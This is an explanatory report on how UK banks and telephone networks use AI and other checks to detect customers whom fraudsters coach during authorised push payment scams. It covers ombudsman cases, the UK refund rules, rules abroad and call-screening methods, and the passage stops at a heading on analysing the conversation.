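# Detecting Customers Coached by Fraudsters During Authorised Push Payments: AI in Banks and Telephone Networks

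## How a coached payment happens and who could notice it

An authorised push payment (APP) is a bank transfer that the account holder instructs, rather than one made without their consent. In an APP scam, a fraudster deceives or manipulates the account holder into making one. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) counts two situations as APP scams in its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Either the fraudster tricks the payer into paying someone other than the person they meant to pay, or the payer pays the intended person for a purpose that turns out to be false.

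The fraudster is often still on the phone while the customer makes the transfer. Some fraudsters also coach the customer, telling them before or during the payment what to do and how to answer the bank. Most UK scam payments travel over Faster Payments, which moves money between banks in near real time, so a bank has very little time to notice the scam. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims. Banks (including app-only banks and payment firms) and telephone companies now use AI to look for signs of a scam in calls, in payments and in what the customer tells the bank.

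### Why the usual checks pass

Banks built most of their security to stop unauthorised fraud, not coached payments. In unauthorised fraud, a thief uses somebody else's card or login, and the bank can catch the thief by asking for something the thief lacks, such as the password, the registered phone or the customer's face. These checks stop a good deal of fraud. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the industry prevented 70p in every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025.

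Identity checks don't catch a coached payment, because the real customer is making it. The password is right, the phone is the usual one and the face matches. A further check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer has typed with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a payment going to the wrong person, but it can't detect that a correctly named payee is lying about an investment.

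A bank's phone call can confirm that a customer wants to make a payment without revealing that a fraudster has deceived her. In 2018 Fiona Philipp and her husband sent £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), the fraudster had posed as an operative of the Financial Conduct Authority working with the National Crime Agency. Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) reports that a police officer had visited the couple at home and warned them of the fraud. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments to ask whether she wished to proceed, and she said yes both times, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023). Her husband had also given a cashier a false answer about the payee.

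The court held that Mrs Philipp's instructions were valid and that a bank must ordinarily carry out such instructions promptly, even if they are unwise. It considered that regulators, government and Parliament should decide who bears the loss. Barclays had established that she wanted to make the payment, but not why.

### One scam, and what each party can see

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints between consumers and financial firms, and its decisions sometimes give the times of a scam's payments to the minute. *DRN-5354745* concerns Miss M, a Santander customer who took a call in August 2024 from someone claiming to work in the bank's fraud team. The caller already knew her address, details of her account and that she also had an account with another firm, R. (Fraudsters often research a victim beforehand, using data breaches and earlier scams.) The caller said there was suspicious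 activity on her Santander account and that she should move her money to R to protect it.

She sent £1,500 at 10:51, £1,700 at 10:52 and £1,600 at 11:21. Santander declined a payment of £1,800 at 11:36, but the same sum went through at 12:38 by open banking, in which an outside firm starts the bank transfer with the customer's consent. The scammer then spent the money from R with various merchants. The earlier payments went by card, so only the 12:38 transfer was strictly a push payment, but the story is typical of a "safe account" scam.

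During a scam like this, different parties hold different pieces of evidence:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Phone network | The calling number, when the call began, whether it is still going on | The payment, or what the caller is saying |
| Handset | The call, whether the number is in the contacts, other apps in use; the sound too, if the owner allows software to analyse it | Whether the payment is normal for this account |
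| Sending bank | Amount, payee, timing, device and account history | The call, unless a network or handset passes on a signal |
| Bank staff | The customer's answers and manner; in a branch, who is nearby | What the fraudster has told the customer to say |
| Receiving bank | The age of the account, money arriving and how fast it leaves | What the payer believes the money is for |

Miss M appeared to Santander to be paying herself, and to R she looked like a customer topping up her account and then spending. A telephone network could at most have seen a call from an unfamiliar number, without seeing the payments. The ombudsman still thought Santander had enough information to act by 12:38, because the day's spending was by then much higher than usual for the account. Santander objected that the money was lost at R, but the ombudsman replied that by August 2024 a bank should have known about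 scams that move money through a victim's own accounts.

Bank staff get involved only if something brings the payment to their attention. In 2025, 79% of APP scam payments went through mobile banking and about 1% through a branch, according to UK Finance, though the branch payments were much larger on average. Counter staff can notice things that no payment record contains. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff alerted the police under the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch teams to spot signs of fraud, and officers arrested two people.

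Once the money reaches the receiving bank, speed matters most. The Channel Islands' financial ombudsman, CIFO, describes the case of Mr P, who made two transfers, of £2,204 and £20,000, while on the phone to someone posing as a bank employee. He continued past an automated warning on the larger transfer. Towards the end of the call he grew suspicious, hung up and rang his real bank, which contacted the receiving bank. Some of the money had already gone, and only £8,629 came back.

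Fraudsters collect such payments through mule accounts, which receive and pass on stolen money and are concentrated at certain firms. According to the PSR, before the refund rules began in October 2024, 48% of scam payments from the 14 largest UK banking groups went to smaller firms outside that group. Those firms handled only 10% of consumer Faster Payments. A receiving bank may therefore have good evidence against an account even when the sending bank has no evidence against the payment.

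### Deception, coaching and coercion

Miss M was deceived, but the ombudsman found no evidence that the scammer had coached her on how to answer the bank. When Santander rang her shortly after the last payment, she told the truth and the scam came to light immediately. An ordinary question would probably have revealed it earlier if the bank had asked one.

Coaching makes the customer's answers unreliable. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5661540*, a caller posing as a police officer told Mrs C, an HSBC customer, in September 2024 that her money was at risk and that an employee of her local branch might be a suspect. He suggested she hang up and ring the police to check. She did, but the fraudsters had stayed on the line, and another of them answered. They told her to protect her savings by buying two watches for £40,250 from a jeweller in her town. An employee at the HSBC branch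 asked what the payment was for, and she gave an ordinary, believable reason. After she collected the watches, a man attacked her outside her home and stole them.

Apart from its size, that payment had almost no features that a computer could have flagged as suspicious. The payee was a long-established local business, and the customer was standing in the branch. The fraudsters had also told her that the staff, who might have helped her, were suspects. The ombudsman accepted that questions alone would probably not have exposed the scam. But he wrote that a bank "can't always take a customer's explanation at face value", because fraudsters so often tell victims to mislead it. He thought a clear spoken warning about criminals who pose as the police would more likely than not have stopped her, since she was already wavering and the scam had not been going on for long.

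A coached customer may still respond to what the bank tells her, even when her answers are useless. Asking her outright whether she has been coached is a weaker test. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5779387*, a Co-operative Bank customer who was making payments to a scam told the bank that nobody had coached her or told her to lie.

Coercion is pressure by threat, fear or control. It can come on top of the other two, as it did for Mrs E in the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-6063761*. The scammers first gained remote access to her home computer by posing as her telecoms company. They then persuaded her that a technology firm had paid money into her account and that she had to send it back. They threatened her with the police and prison, and showed her a photograph of a "killer" who had supposedly hacked her. Over six days in August 2024 she made 14 payments totalling more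 than £17,000, by debit card and mostly at the Post Office. Card payments fall outside the definition of an APP scam, but the pressure would have worked in the same way on a transfer.

HSBC and Mrs E disagree about what happened when they spoke. The bank's notes describe a call in which staff mentioned that scammers tell people to lie to their bank, and refused a payment; one entry reads "Not honest re purpose". Mrs E says that she rang only to unblock her card and that nobody discussed scams with her. HSBC could not produce a recording. In a provisional decision in December 2025, the ombudsman thought it likely that the bank did question her and that the scammers were coercing her about how to answer. He thought that she could not answer freely and that even an effective warning at that point would not have prevented the loss.

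Mrs E was using her partner's phone because her own would not hold a charge. Although the scammers were in constant contact with her, a check on whether her own mobile number was on a call would have found nothing.

### When there is no call to detect

A live scam call isolates the victim while the payments are being made. CIFO's *Vishing attack on complainant leads to loss of funds* describes how Mrs Y spent most of a day in January 2021 making payments on the instructions of a caller who had told her not to contact anyone or use her mobile. While such a call lasts, it is at least a sign that could be detected.

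In investment and romance scams, the fraudster may spend weeks building trust and preparing the customer for the bank's questions. The customer then opens the banking app alone, with no call in progress. UK Finance reports an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam, more than for any other type of scam. Investment scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to spot. Customers who trust the payee are likely to continue regardless of the warning, and some take years to realise that they were victims.

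Direct intervention by friends or family can sometimes strengthen the scammer's influence, Cecilie Fjellhøy told the payments news site The Paypers. She lost nearly £200,000 to a romance scam and later advised Starling Bank on detecting them. For these scams, the useful evidence is the series of payments over time and the customer's own account of the relationship or investment. A phone network can add little at the moment of payment, even if the scam began with a cold call.

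### How much of it starts by phone

Members of the trade body UK Finance reported APP losses of £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% on the year before, across 248,070 cases. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures for the first half of 2026, when APP losses were £316 million, up 22% on the same months of 2025, across 138,345 cases. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) finds a different trend, partly because it counts scams by when they happened, while UK Finance's totals count cases by when they were closed.

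Telecommunications account for a small share of cases and a much larger share of the money:

| Year | Share of cases starting by telecoms | Share of losses starting by telecoms | Share of losses with unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18% | 45% | 4% |
| 2023 | 16% | 43% | 11% |
| 2024 | 16% | 36% | 18% |
| 2025 | 17% | 28% | 24% |

Business Quarter reports that the telecoms share was 16% of cases and 33% of losses in the first half of 2026. The fall up to 2025 is partly due to missing information, since banks could not establish where a growing share of the losses began. Telecoms' share of the remaining losses fell from about 47% in 2022 to 37% in 2025, which is still a real drop, but a smaller one. The figures depend on what victims report, and they show how a scam started, not how many customers were on a call when they paid. No UK Finance category separates coached payments from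 the rest.

Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff, the classic live-call scam, fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely cause. Losses to investment scams reached £221.5 million in 2025, the highest figure on record and four times the losses to police and bank impersonation. Tools that look for a live call therefore target a serious but shrinking part of the problem.

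### Three things that people call voice agents

A customer-facing agent is an AI that talks or writes to customers on the bank's behalf. One example is Starling's Scam Intelligence agent, which customers have to opt in to. If a customer says they are about to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the agent asks about the relationship, compares the answers with known fraud patterns and may recommend talking to the bank's support team.

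A staff call assistant analyses a call between a customer and a bank employee and advises the employee, who still does the talking. Call screening happens earlier, when a phone network or handset examines the incoming call and may block it or warn the person who answers. Of the three, only call screening can access the fraudster's own words. The other two have to work from what the customer tells the bank, which coaching distorts.

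A call signal is something else again, because it involves no conversation with anyone. It is data from a network or handset showing that the customer is, or has recently been, on a suspicious call. GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) describes a UK service of this general kind, in which mobile operators supply banks with real-time network data to help them judge a payment. (The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade body.)

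Three terms help describe the mistakes that all these systems make. A false alarm is a genuine payment or call that a system flags as a scam. Recall is the share of real scams that the system flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real scams. A bank that stopped every £40,000 payment to a jeweller would have caught Mrs C's payment and had perfect recall for that kind of scam, but most of the payments it stopped would have been genuine, so its precision would have been low.

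## Who pays: the UK reimbursement rules

Before October 2024, a British scam victim's chance of a refund depended largely on which bank they used. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, the Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM), and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams. Frontier Economics put the figure at 17% for banks outside the code, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

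The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make refunds compulsory. The PSR directed Pay.UK, the company that operates Faster Payments, to write a refund duty into the system's rules, and directed banks to follow them. The Bank of England made nearly identical rules for CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. These rules form the reimbursement requirement, which applies to payments made since 7 October 2024.

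### Which payments qualify

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the terms. Individuals, very small businesses and charities can claim. The payment must have been part of an APP scam and have gone over Faster Payments or CHAPS from one UK account to another that the customer does not control. Transfers that start through open banking are also covered.

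The condition about control excludes many coached payments, because fraudsters often have victims move money through the victims' own accounts. A customer who sends savings to her own account at a crypto exchange, and then pays the fraudster in cryptocurrency, has no claim under the rule. A transfer between her own bank accounts doesn't qualify either, unless the evidence shows that she did not really control the receiving account. A case like Miss M's would raise the question of control, because the scammer spent her money after it reached her account at R.

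Sometimes the customer moves her savings to her own account at another bank and pays the fraudster from there. The rule then covers only the payment to the fraudster, so the other bank has to handle the claim, although it may have little information about her. Her main bank owes nothing under the rule.

The rule also excludes payments abroad, so Mrs Philipp would still have no claim. It doesn't cover card payments like Mrs E's, payments for unlawful purposes, or civil disputes, such as a quarrel with a genuine builder over bad work. If a fraudster takes control of an account and sends the money himself, the payment is unauthorised, so this rule doesn't apply, but the separate law on unauthorised payments may.

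### From claim to refund

A claim goes through these steps:

1. The customer reports the scam to the sending bank, at most 13 months after the last payment in the claim.
2. The sending bank notifies every receiving bank within two hours and gives each a chance to provide evidence.
3. The sending bank alone decides the claim, normally within five business days. It can stop the clock while it waits for information it needs, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day and explain its decision in writing.
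4. It refunds the customer and then asks the receiving bank for half, which the receiving bank must pay within five business days.
5. A customer who disagrees with the decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The sending bank may keep back an excess of up to £100 per claim. The PSR allowed this because it worried that customers who felt sure of a refund would take less care. The excess is optional, and the bank cannot apply it to a vulnerable customer. Whether the bank applies it also changes how the two banks share the cost. For a £10,000 scam with one receiving bank, which takes every deduction open to it, the sums work out like this:

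| Case | Customer receives | Receiving bank pays | Sending bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending bank applies the full excess | £9,900 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
| Sending bank waives the excess | £10,000 | £4,950 | £5,050 |
| Customer is vulnerable | £10,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* explain that the receiving bank cannot deduct its £50 in the last row because the sending bank had no choice about the excess.

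Banks need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, even to vulnerable customers. In March 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) was presenting a cap of £415,000 to the industry, but it chose the lower figure before the rule began. It expected £85,000 to cover 99.8% of scams in full. Frontier Economics found that more than 99% of reimbursable claims, and more than 95% of their value, fall under the cap, leaving only the few victims with the largest losses above it.

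The 13-month limit for claims may matter more. Refundee, a firm that represents scam victims, gave Frontier Economics data on 594 investment fraud cases, which suggested that victims may take as long as 18 months on average to report. The limit runs from the last payment, so a customer whom the fraudster keeps persuading to pay has longer to claim, but someone who made her final payment early and believed in the investment for another year and a half would be too late.

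These terms have not changed since the rule began. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with any changes to follow within six months. The consultation is due to cover claims that banks cannot resolve in 35 business days. It may also cover new guidance on customer caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. The regulator also planned to discuss the 13-month limit with banks and consumer groups before the consultation.

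### What a customer must do

A bank can refuse an otherwise valid claim if the customer was party to the fraud or, through gross negligence, fell short of the consumer standard of caution.

The consumer standard of caution sets four duties. The customer should have regard to interventions by her bank or the police, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable requests for information about her claim, and agree to the scam being reported to the police. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), a bank can expect nothing more of her and may not add other duties in its terms and conditions.

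For a coached payment, the customer's duty to have regard to interventions matters most, but few warnings are good enough to trigger it. An intervention must be specific to the customer, the scam and the transaction, and it must make clear how likely the bank thinks the payment is to be a scam. Standard text shown on most transfers does not count, and neither does advice on a public website. A written warning counts only if the bank actively brings it to the customer's attention.

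A customer who goes ahead with a payment after a proper warning may still have had regard to it, because that only means taking it into account before deciding. Even if she ignored it, the bank bears the whole burden of proving gross negligence, which the PSR treats as "a significant degree of carelessness" and as worse than ordinary negligence in law. The bank has to consider how specific and certain its warning was, how complex the scam was, whether the customer was under the scammer's influence, and whether the bank should have stopped the payment. Talking to the customer doesn't make her solely responsible for judging the risk.

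A customer's past claims can count for or against her. Repeated losses to similar scams may suggest carelessness but, according to the guidance for banks, may equally be a sign of vulnerability.

A bank cannot use the standard against a vulnerable customer. Banks must use the Financial Conduct Authority's definition of a vulnerable customer as somebody whose personal circumstances, even temporary ones, make them "especially susceptible to harm". The Payment Systems Regulator's legal text, *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), also requires the vulnerability to have had a material impact on the customer's ability to protect herself from the scam in question. A recent bereavement might well pass that test in a romance scam but have no bearing on a fake invoice scam. The reasoning is that the threat of losing a refund is supposed to make people careful, but it does little for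 someone whose circumstances impair her ability to be careful.

### The customer who was coached to lie

The guidance has no special provision for a customer who gave the bank a false reason for her payment because a fraudster told her to, but the general terms largely cover her case.

Suppose a customer is on the phone to a fraudster posing as a police officer. On his instructions, she tells her banking app that she is paying a builder, so the app shows her a warning about builders who ask for large deposits. She continues and sends the fraudster £12,000.

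The lie alone does not disqualify her from a refund. None of the four duties requires her to answer the bank truthfully when making a payment; the duty about information covers requests the bank makes afterwards to assess the claim. The lie also does not make her a party to the fraud, because she was its target.

The bank would have to argue that she disregarded its warning. But the warning described a different scam and did not mention fake police officers, and the guidance requires interventions to be specific to the scam. The bank could reply that it tailored the warning to the only payment reason it had, and that her answer had misled it. That seems a fair complaint, but the guidance makes no exception for it.

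Suppose instead that an employee rings her and explains that the bank believes the payment is a scam, that criminals pose as police officers, and that they tell people to lie to their bank. She still repeats the story about the builder. The bank now has a real case for gross negligence, because this time the intervention closely describes her situation and conveys near certainty. It still might not win, because the fraudster may have told her that the bank's staff were suspects, as happened to Mrs C, and the bank has to take such manipulation into account. The bank would also have to explain why it let the payment go if it was so sure.

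Victims are sometimes too ashamed or frightened to tell the bank everything when they make a claim. Under the guidance, this reluctance is not automatically gross negligence and may indicate vulnerability. A customer who had been coerced, as Mrs E was, could plausibly argue that the threats made her vulnerable during the scam, and the bank would have to judge that on the facts of her case.

### How differently banks apply the rule

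Because so much is left to judgement, banks have reached very different results. Frontier Economics found that banks overall had rejected 3% of in-scope claims for lack of caution since October 2024. One firm rejected more than 25% for this reason, while others rejected none. Firms also differed in how often they judged the customer vulnerable, from 2% of claims to 38%.

Differences between banks' customers may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain such a wide range when every firm is supposed to use the same definition. Large banks that had belonged to the voluntary code were generally more willing to find a customer vulnerable. A coached customer could therefore give two banks the same answers and be reimbursed by only one.

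Firms also differ in smaller decisions. Former members of the code applied the excess in 53% of cases, compared with 93% at other firms. Some banks voluntarily refund nearly everything above the £85,000 cap, while some refund nothing above it. Complaints to the Ombudsman were equivalent to 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four firms from outside the code.

In interviews with Frontier Economics, banks said the caution exception was hard to use even when they believed the customer had been careless, which is roughly what one would expect given the burden of proof. The low overall rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that banks think their customers are careful.

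### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% and 97%

Three figures for the share of losses that victims get back are in circulation. They differ mostly because they divide by different things.

According to Frontier Economics, banks refunded 65% of all confirmed APP scam losses, up from 54% before the rule. Those losses include many that the rule does not cover, such as payments to crypto exchanges, as well as claims that banks rejected. UK Finance's 2025 figures for personal customers show almost the same share, with £320 million returned out of £500 million lost.

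The 88% figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026). It is the value of refunds as a share of the value of claims that banks accepted as reimbursable, so it excludes rejected claims. It is below 100% partly because an accepted claim can include the excess, money above the cap, or individual payments that did not qualify.

As a rough estimate, if the two rates covered the same scams, about £74 of every £100 lost would be in claims that banks accepted. Customers would get back £65 of that and lose the other £9. The remaining £26 would be in claims that never qualified or that banks refused.

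In July 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator gave 97% as the reimbursement rate for in-scope claims, without explaining how it was calculated. The figure may be a share of claims instead of pounds, which would match the 3% that banks reject for lack of caution. Or it may leave out money that firms do not have to reimburse, such as the excess. Either explanation would be consistent with the other two figures.

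Of the three figures, the 65% is the best guide to what happens to scam victims in general. The 88% is nearly useless for comparing how strict banks are, because a bank could reject every doubtful claim outright without lowering its score. All three exclude people who never claim. In a survey the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) published a year after the rule began, 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back, and 71% of people said they did not know about the policy.

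The dashboard, last updated on 30 July 2026, covers the 18 months to the end of March 2026:

| Measure | October 2024 to March 2026 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money refunded | £316 million | £72.6 million |
| Refund rate on reimbursable claims | 88% | 89% |
| All claims | about 438,300 | about 86,500 |
| Reimbursable claims | about 301,500 | about 58,400 |
| Closed within five business days | 82% | 82% |
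| Rejected for lack of caution | 3% | 2% (about 1,700) |

The £316 million is unrelated to UK Finance's identical figure for APP losses in the first half of 2026. The quarter's refunds were the highest since the rule began. The 1,700 rejections are 2% of all claims, including those outside the rule, but would be nearer 3% of reimbursable claims.

### What the rule makes worth detecting

Under the reimbursement requirement, a sending bank can expect to pay about half of what a coached customer loses, whether or not anyone at the bank noticed the coaching, so it has a financial reason to detect it. If banks paid only when they were at fault, some might prefer not to collect evidence of coaching, because it could be used against them.

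How much a bank should spend on stopping suspicious payments depends on the size of the payments and the precision of its system. Suppose the system flags 100 payments of £10,000, of which one is a scam, and the bank stops them all. It saves £4,950, its share of one refund, but inconveniences 99 customers whose payments were genuine. Stopping the payments saves the bank money overall if each false alarm costs it less than about £50. If ten of the 100 were scams, that limit would rise to about £550. With payments of £500 and one scam in 100, it would be only about £2.

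So the rule encourages banks to look hardest at large payments and to use any signal that improves precision. A call signal could improve precision because it does not depend on the customer's answers. The calculation also leaves out the harm a false alarm does to the customer, such as a missed house purchase, unless she complains or changes banks.

Better detection can also help the sending bank rely on the caution exception, which requires a warning that fitted the scam. A coached customer's stated reason for paying will often point to the wrong scam. If she says she is paying a builder, a bank that knows she is on a suspicious call can warn her about phone scams instead of builder scams. But the more certain the bank is that she is being scammed, the harder it becomes to justify letting the payment through.

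The receiving bank can detect the mule account, but it usually has no contact with the victim, so it cannot detect coaching directly. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing towards refunds. Now they pay half, even if the sending bank overlooked obvious signs of fraud, because the sending bank alone decides the claim.

The effect on sending banks varied more. Those outside the voluntary code had rarely refunded anyone, so they gained a strong new reason to stop scams. A bank that had already refunded most of its victims can now recover half of each refund, which in theory gives it less reason to prevent each scam. Frontier Economics believes the rule mainly reinforced the incentives these banks already had, and banks named the rule as an important reason for strengthening their controls. For most firms the annual cost of refunds fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue,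 but at one it rose by 2.6% of revenue.

These incentives apply only to payments the rule covers. A bank owes no refund under the rule when a fraudster coaches a customer to send money abroad or to her own crypto account, although the Ombudsman may still find that the bank should have stepped in.

### Telephone companies in the UK and abroad

Telephone companies pay nothing under the UK rule, even when the scam began with a call that a network could have blocked. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees objected that the rule puts the pressure on banks and not on the companies through which fraudsters reach their victims. Business Quarter reports that UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies, and the PSR's managing director, David Geale, has called for a "step-change" in their approach.

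The EU is about to require telephone and internet companies to take measures to detect and stop impersonation fraud on their networks, including faked caller numbers. The duty is in its new Payment Services Regulation, as quoted in The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The bank still pays the refund. Under Article 59, it must repay the full amount when a fraudster posed as that bank, using a channel that appeared to belong to it, and manipulated the customer into paying. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, which it can base only on reasonable suspicion of fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

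This refund has no £85,000 cap, but it covers far fewer scams than the British one. A victim of a fake police officer, like Mrs C, would get no refund under Article 59. The regulation is also stricter on online platforms than on telephone companies. PYMNTS reports that platforms will be liable to banks if they fail to remove fraudulent financial content after someone notifies them of it. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so not before the second half of 2028.

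Australia has focused more on companies' duties than on refunds. The Scams Prevention Framework, which its Parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to impose duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A company that breaches these duties can face penalties and claims for compensation, but victims have no automatic right to a refund. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, complains that many victims still bear the loss.

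Singapore went further in making telephone companies pay. Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, which it introduced in December 2024, a telephone company must compensate the victim if it failed in its duties to filter scam text messages and the bank met its own obligations. However, the framework covers phishing, in which the fraudster steals the customer's login details and takes the money himself, and not transfers that customers make themselves while on the phone to a fraudster.

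## Screening the incoming call on networks and handsets

UK telephone companies pay nothing towards refunds, but they carry the fraudster's call before the bank has any payment to examine. In a February 2026 survey for *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, 37% of UK phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months. Ofcom puts losses to phone-call scams at very roughly £200 million a year, including cases where the fraudster, rather than the customer, makes the payment.

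A phone company can block a call if the number it displays cannot be genuine. It can also score the caller on how the number has been used recently, and put a warning on the customer's screen while the phone rings. Once the customer answers, software on the handset can analyse the conversation, and this is the only one of these checks that uses what the caller says.

### Blocking fake numbers

Every call carries two numbers. Phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call came from, while the Presentation Number appears on the customer's screen. The two can differ for legitimate reasons, for instance when a call centre rings on behalf of several businesses. Fraudsters exploit this to "spoof" a number, which means displaying one that isn't theirs.

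Networks look for spoofing by comparing the displayed number with the call's route. A call that arrives from abroad showing a UK landline number is suspicious, and Ofcom expects networks to block most of these. Ofcom also keeps a Do Not Originate list of numbers that banks and public bodies use only for receiving calls. No genuine call should come from a number on the list, so blocking calls that show these numbers should cause almost no false alarms.

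Major networks block about 1% of the calls that reach them as suspected scam or nuisance calls, according to Ofcom, which calculates the share from figures that operators must submit each month. This figure does not measure the losses prevented. When BT began blocking calls from abroad that showed UK landline numbers, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month and told Ofcom it had received very few complaints about genuine calls being blocked.

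Some fraudsters then seem to have switched to spoofing mobile numbers. Networks couldn't treat these the same way, because a call from abroad showing a UK mobile number may come from a British customer on holiday. If she rings home over 4G or 5G, the call normally passes through her own UK network, which can check the number. Over 2G or 3G, it may arrive through intermediaries that can't check it.

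In early 2026, Ofcom asked the mobile operators how many calls from abroad displayed UK mobile numbers and how many calls their travelling customers had made. There were about six times as many incoming calls as travelling customers were known to have made, with individual operators' estimates ranging from four to thirteen times. Some of the excess comes from legitimate internet phone services, and no available data reliably separates those calls from spoofed ones. Even so, Ofcom thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of these spoofed calls a year.

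From 15 July 2027, Ofcom expects networks to show the number as withheld unless they can verify the call. The call will still go through. The consumer group Which? asked Ofcom to look harder at blocking unverified calls outright, but Ofcom decided this could stop genuine travellers from getting through. Requiring a label such as "potential scam" would also have been hard, because phones and networks handle such messages differently.

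Withholding the number may only modestly reduce how many people answer. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number, and 17% said the same of a withheld number. Ofcom expects people who answer withheld calls to be more cautious. The Communications Council UK, a trade body, worries that customers will put too much trust in the mobile numbers they can still see. Some genuine travellers' numbers will also be withheld, so their calls may never reach people who pay for a service that rejects anonymous calls.

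None of this stops a fraudster who has a real UK number. Some run SIM farms, which use and discard large numbers of genuine SIM cards. Others get numbers through phone companies that don't check their customers properly. Ofcom's *Call traceback* page lists a £437,500 fine in October 2026 for Tismi, a provider that failed to take proper steps against misuse of its numbers. It also lists investigations into Vonage Business and Voxbone that opened the month before. Hiya, a company that sells call screening to phone networks, told Ofcom that verified calls in the US still attract many complaints about fraud. Hiya has a commercial interest in saying so, but the British cases are consistent with this.

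### Scoring callers by their behaviour

If the number is real, a network can still look at how its owner uses it. The Indian operator Airtel launched a system to do this in September 2024. According to GSMA's *Airtel use case* (2025), the system examines how fast a number makes calls, the ratio of incoming to outgoing calls, how often the SIM card moves between devices, and whether the calls spread across an unusual area. A number used to call hundreds of strangers an hour that gets hardly any calls back will look suspicious regardless of what the caller says.

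Airtel's system analyses more than 2.4 billion calls a day and flags 4% of them, or about 96 million, as spam. Spam includes unwanted sales calls as well as scams, and the figures don't show how many of the flagged calls were scams. They also don't show how many scams the system missed or whether flagging calls prevented any losses.

Scoring should work best against fraudsters who call many people from the same number. A new number has little history to score. A fraudster who keeps one victim on the line for hours, as Mrs Y's did, also makes few calls in that time, although the gang may have used the same number to look for victims beforehand. According to the GSMA's case study, much of the fraud in India has moved to messaging apps, where calls leave no ordinary phone record for the network to score.

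### Warning labels in the UK

Virgin Media O2 has offered O2 customers a free call-labelling service, Call Defence, since November 2024. When an unknown number calls, Hiya's software assesses how the number has been used, and the phone may display a warning such as "suspected scam". The service also blocks known fraudulent numbers.

Virgin Media O2 (2026) announced in March that it had labelled more than 1 billion calls and was labelling about 70 million a month. A year earlier, it had reported 50 million a month in *AI flagging 50 million scam and nuisance calls every month*. The company attributes the growth to more customers having compatible phones and software, so the increase is not evidence that scam calls are becoming more common.

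These counts of flags are the operator's own. It also reports that customers answer calls labelled "suspected scam" 42% less often than unflagged calls, and that the labelled calls are 89% shorter. If customers answered 50 of every 100 unflagged calls, they would still answer 29 of every 100 labelled ones.

The label may not have caused the whole difference. Many scam calls are recorded messages, which people tend to hang up on anyway, while unflagged calls include ones that customers want. A fairer test would be to show the warning on a random half of the calls Hiya considers suspicious and compare the two halves, though some customers would then get no warning. Even then, the operator would need data from banks to find out whether the labels reduced losses.

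Vodafone (2026) launched a similar feature, Scam Call Protection, on 15 April 2026. It flags known scam numbers and unusual calling activity before the customer answers. It is part of a security package that costs £2 a month after three free months. Vodafone's announcement contains no figures for accuracy or results. Hiya (2026) supplies this service too, so two of the UK's large mobile networks depend on the same company to decide which callers look suspicious.

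### Genuine callers with a bad label

A genuine business can trigger these systems by making a lot of calls that people don't want. *How to Build Trusted and Secure Communications with Outbound Calls* (2025), a guide from the call-centre trade body CCMA, distinguishes fraud labels, which reflect known fraud patterns, from spam labels, which reflect user reports or the way a number makes calls. It argues that when businesses complain of mislabelling, the usual cause is a calling pattern that people find intrusive. Such a pattern is a reasonable basis for the label "likely nuisance", but a much weaker one for "suspected scam".

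Call screening could mistake a bank's fraud team for a scammer. The team rings many customers about suspicious payments, and they probably haven't saved its number, so its calling pattern roughly resembles a spammer's. If the number were labelled as a scam, some customers would ignore a call meant to protect them.

O2 (2024) advised customers who noticed a wrong label to contact the business, which could then resolve it with Hiya. This relies on someone answering the call despite the warning and then reporting the error. Neither Virgin Media O2's announcement nor Vodafone's gives the number of genuine callers wrongly labelled.

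Ofcom has gone further for text messages. Its new rules require providers to identify, monitor and deal with messages they blocked in error, ISPreview's *Ofcom Introduce New UK Rules to Tackle Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026) reports. Ofcom dropped a proposal to make providers tell senders about certain blocked messages. The rules don't apply to labels on calls.

### Analysing the conversation

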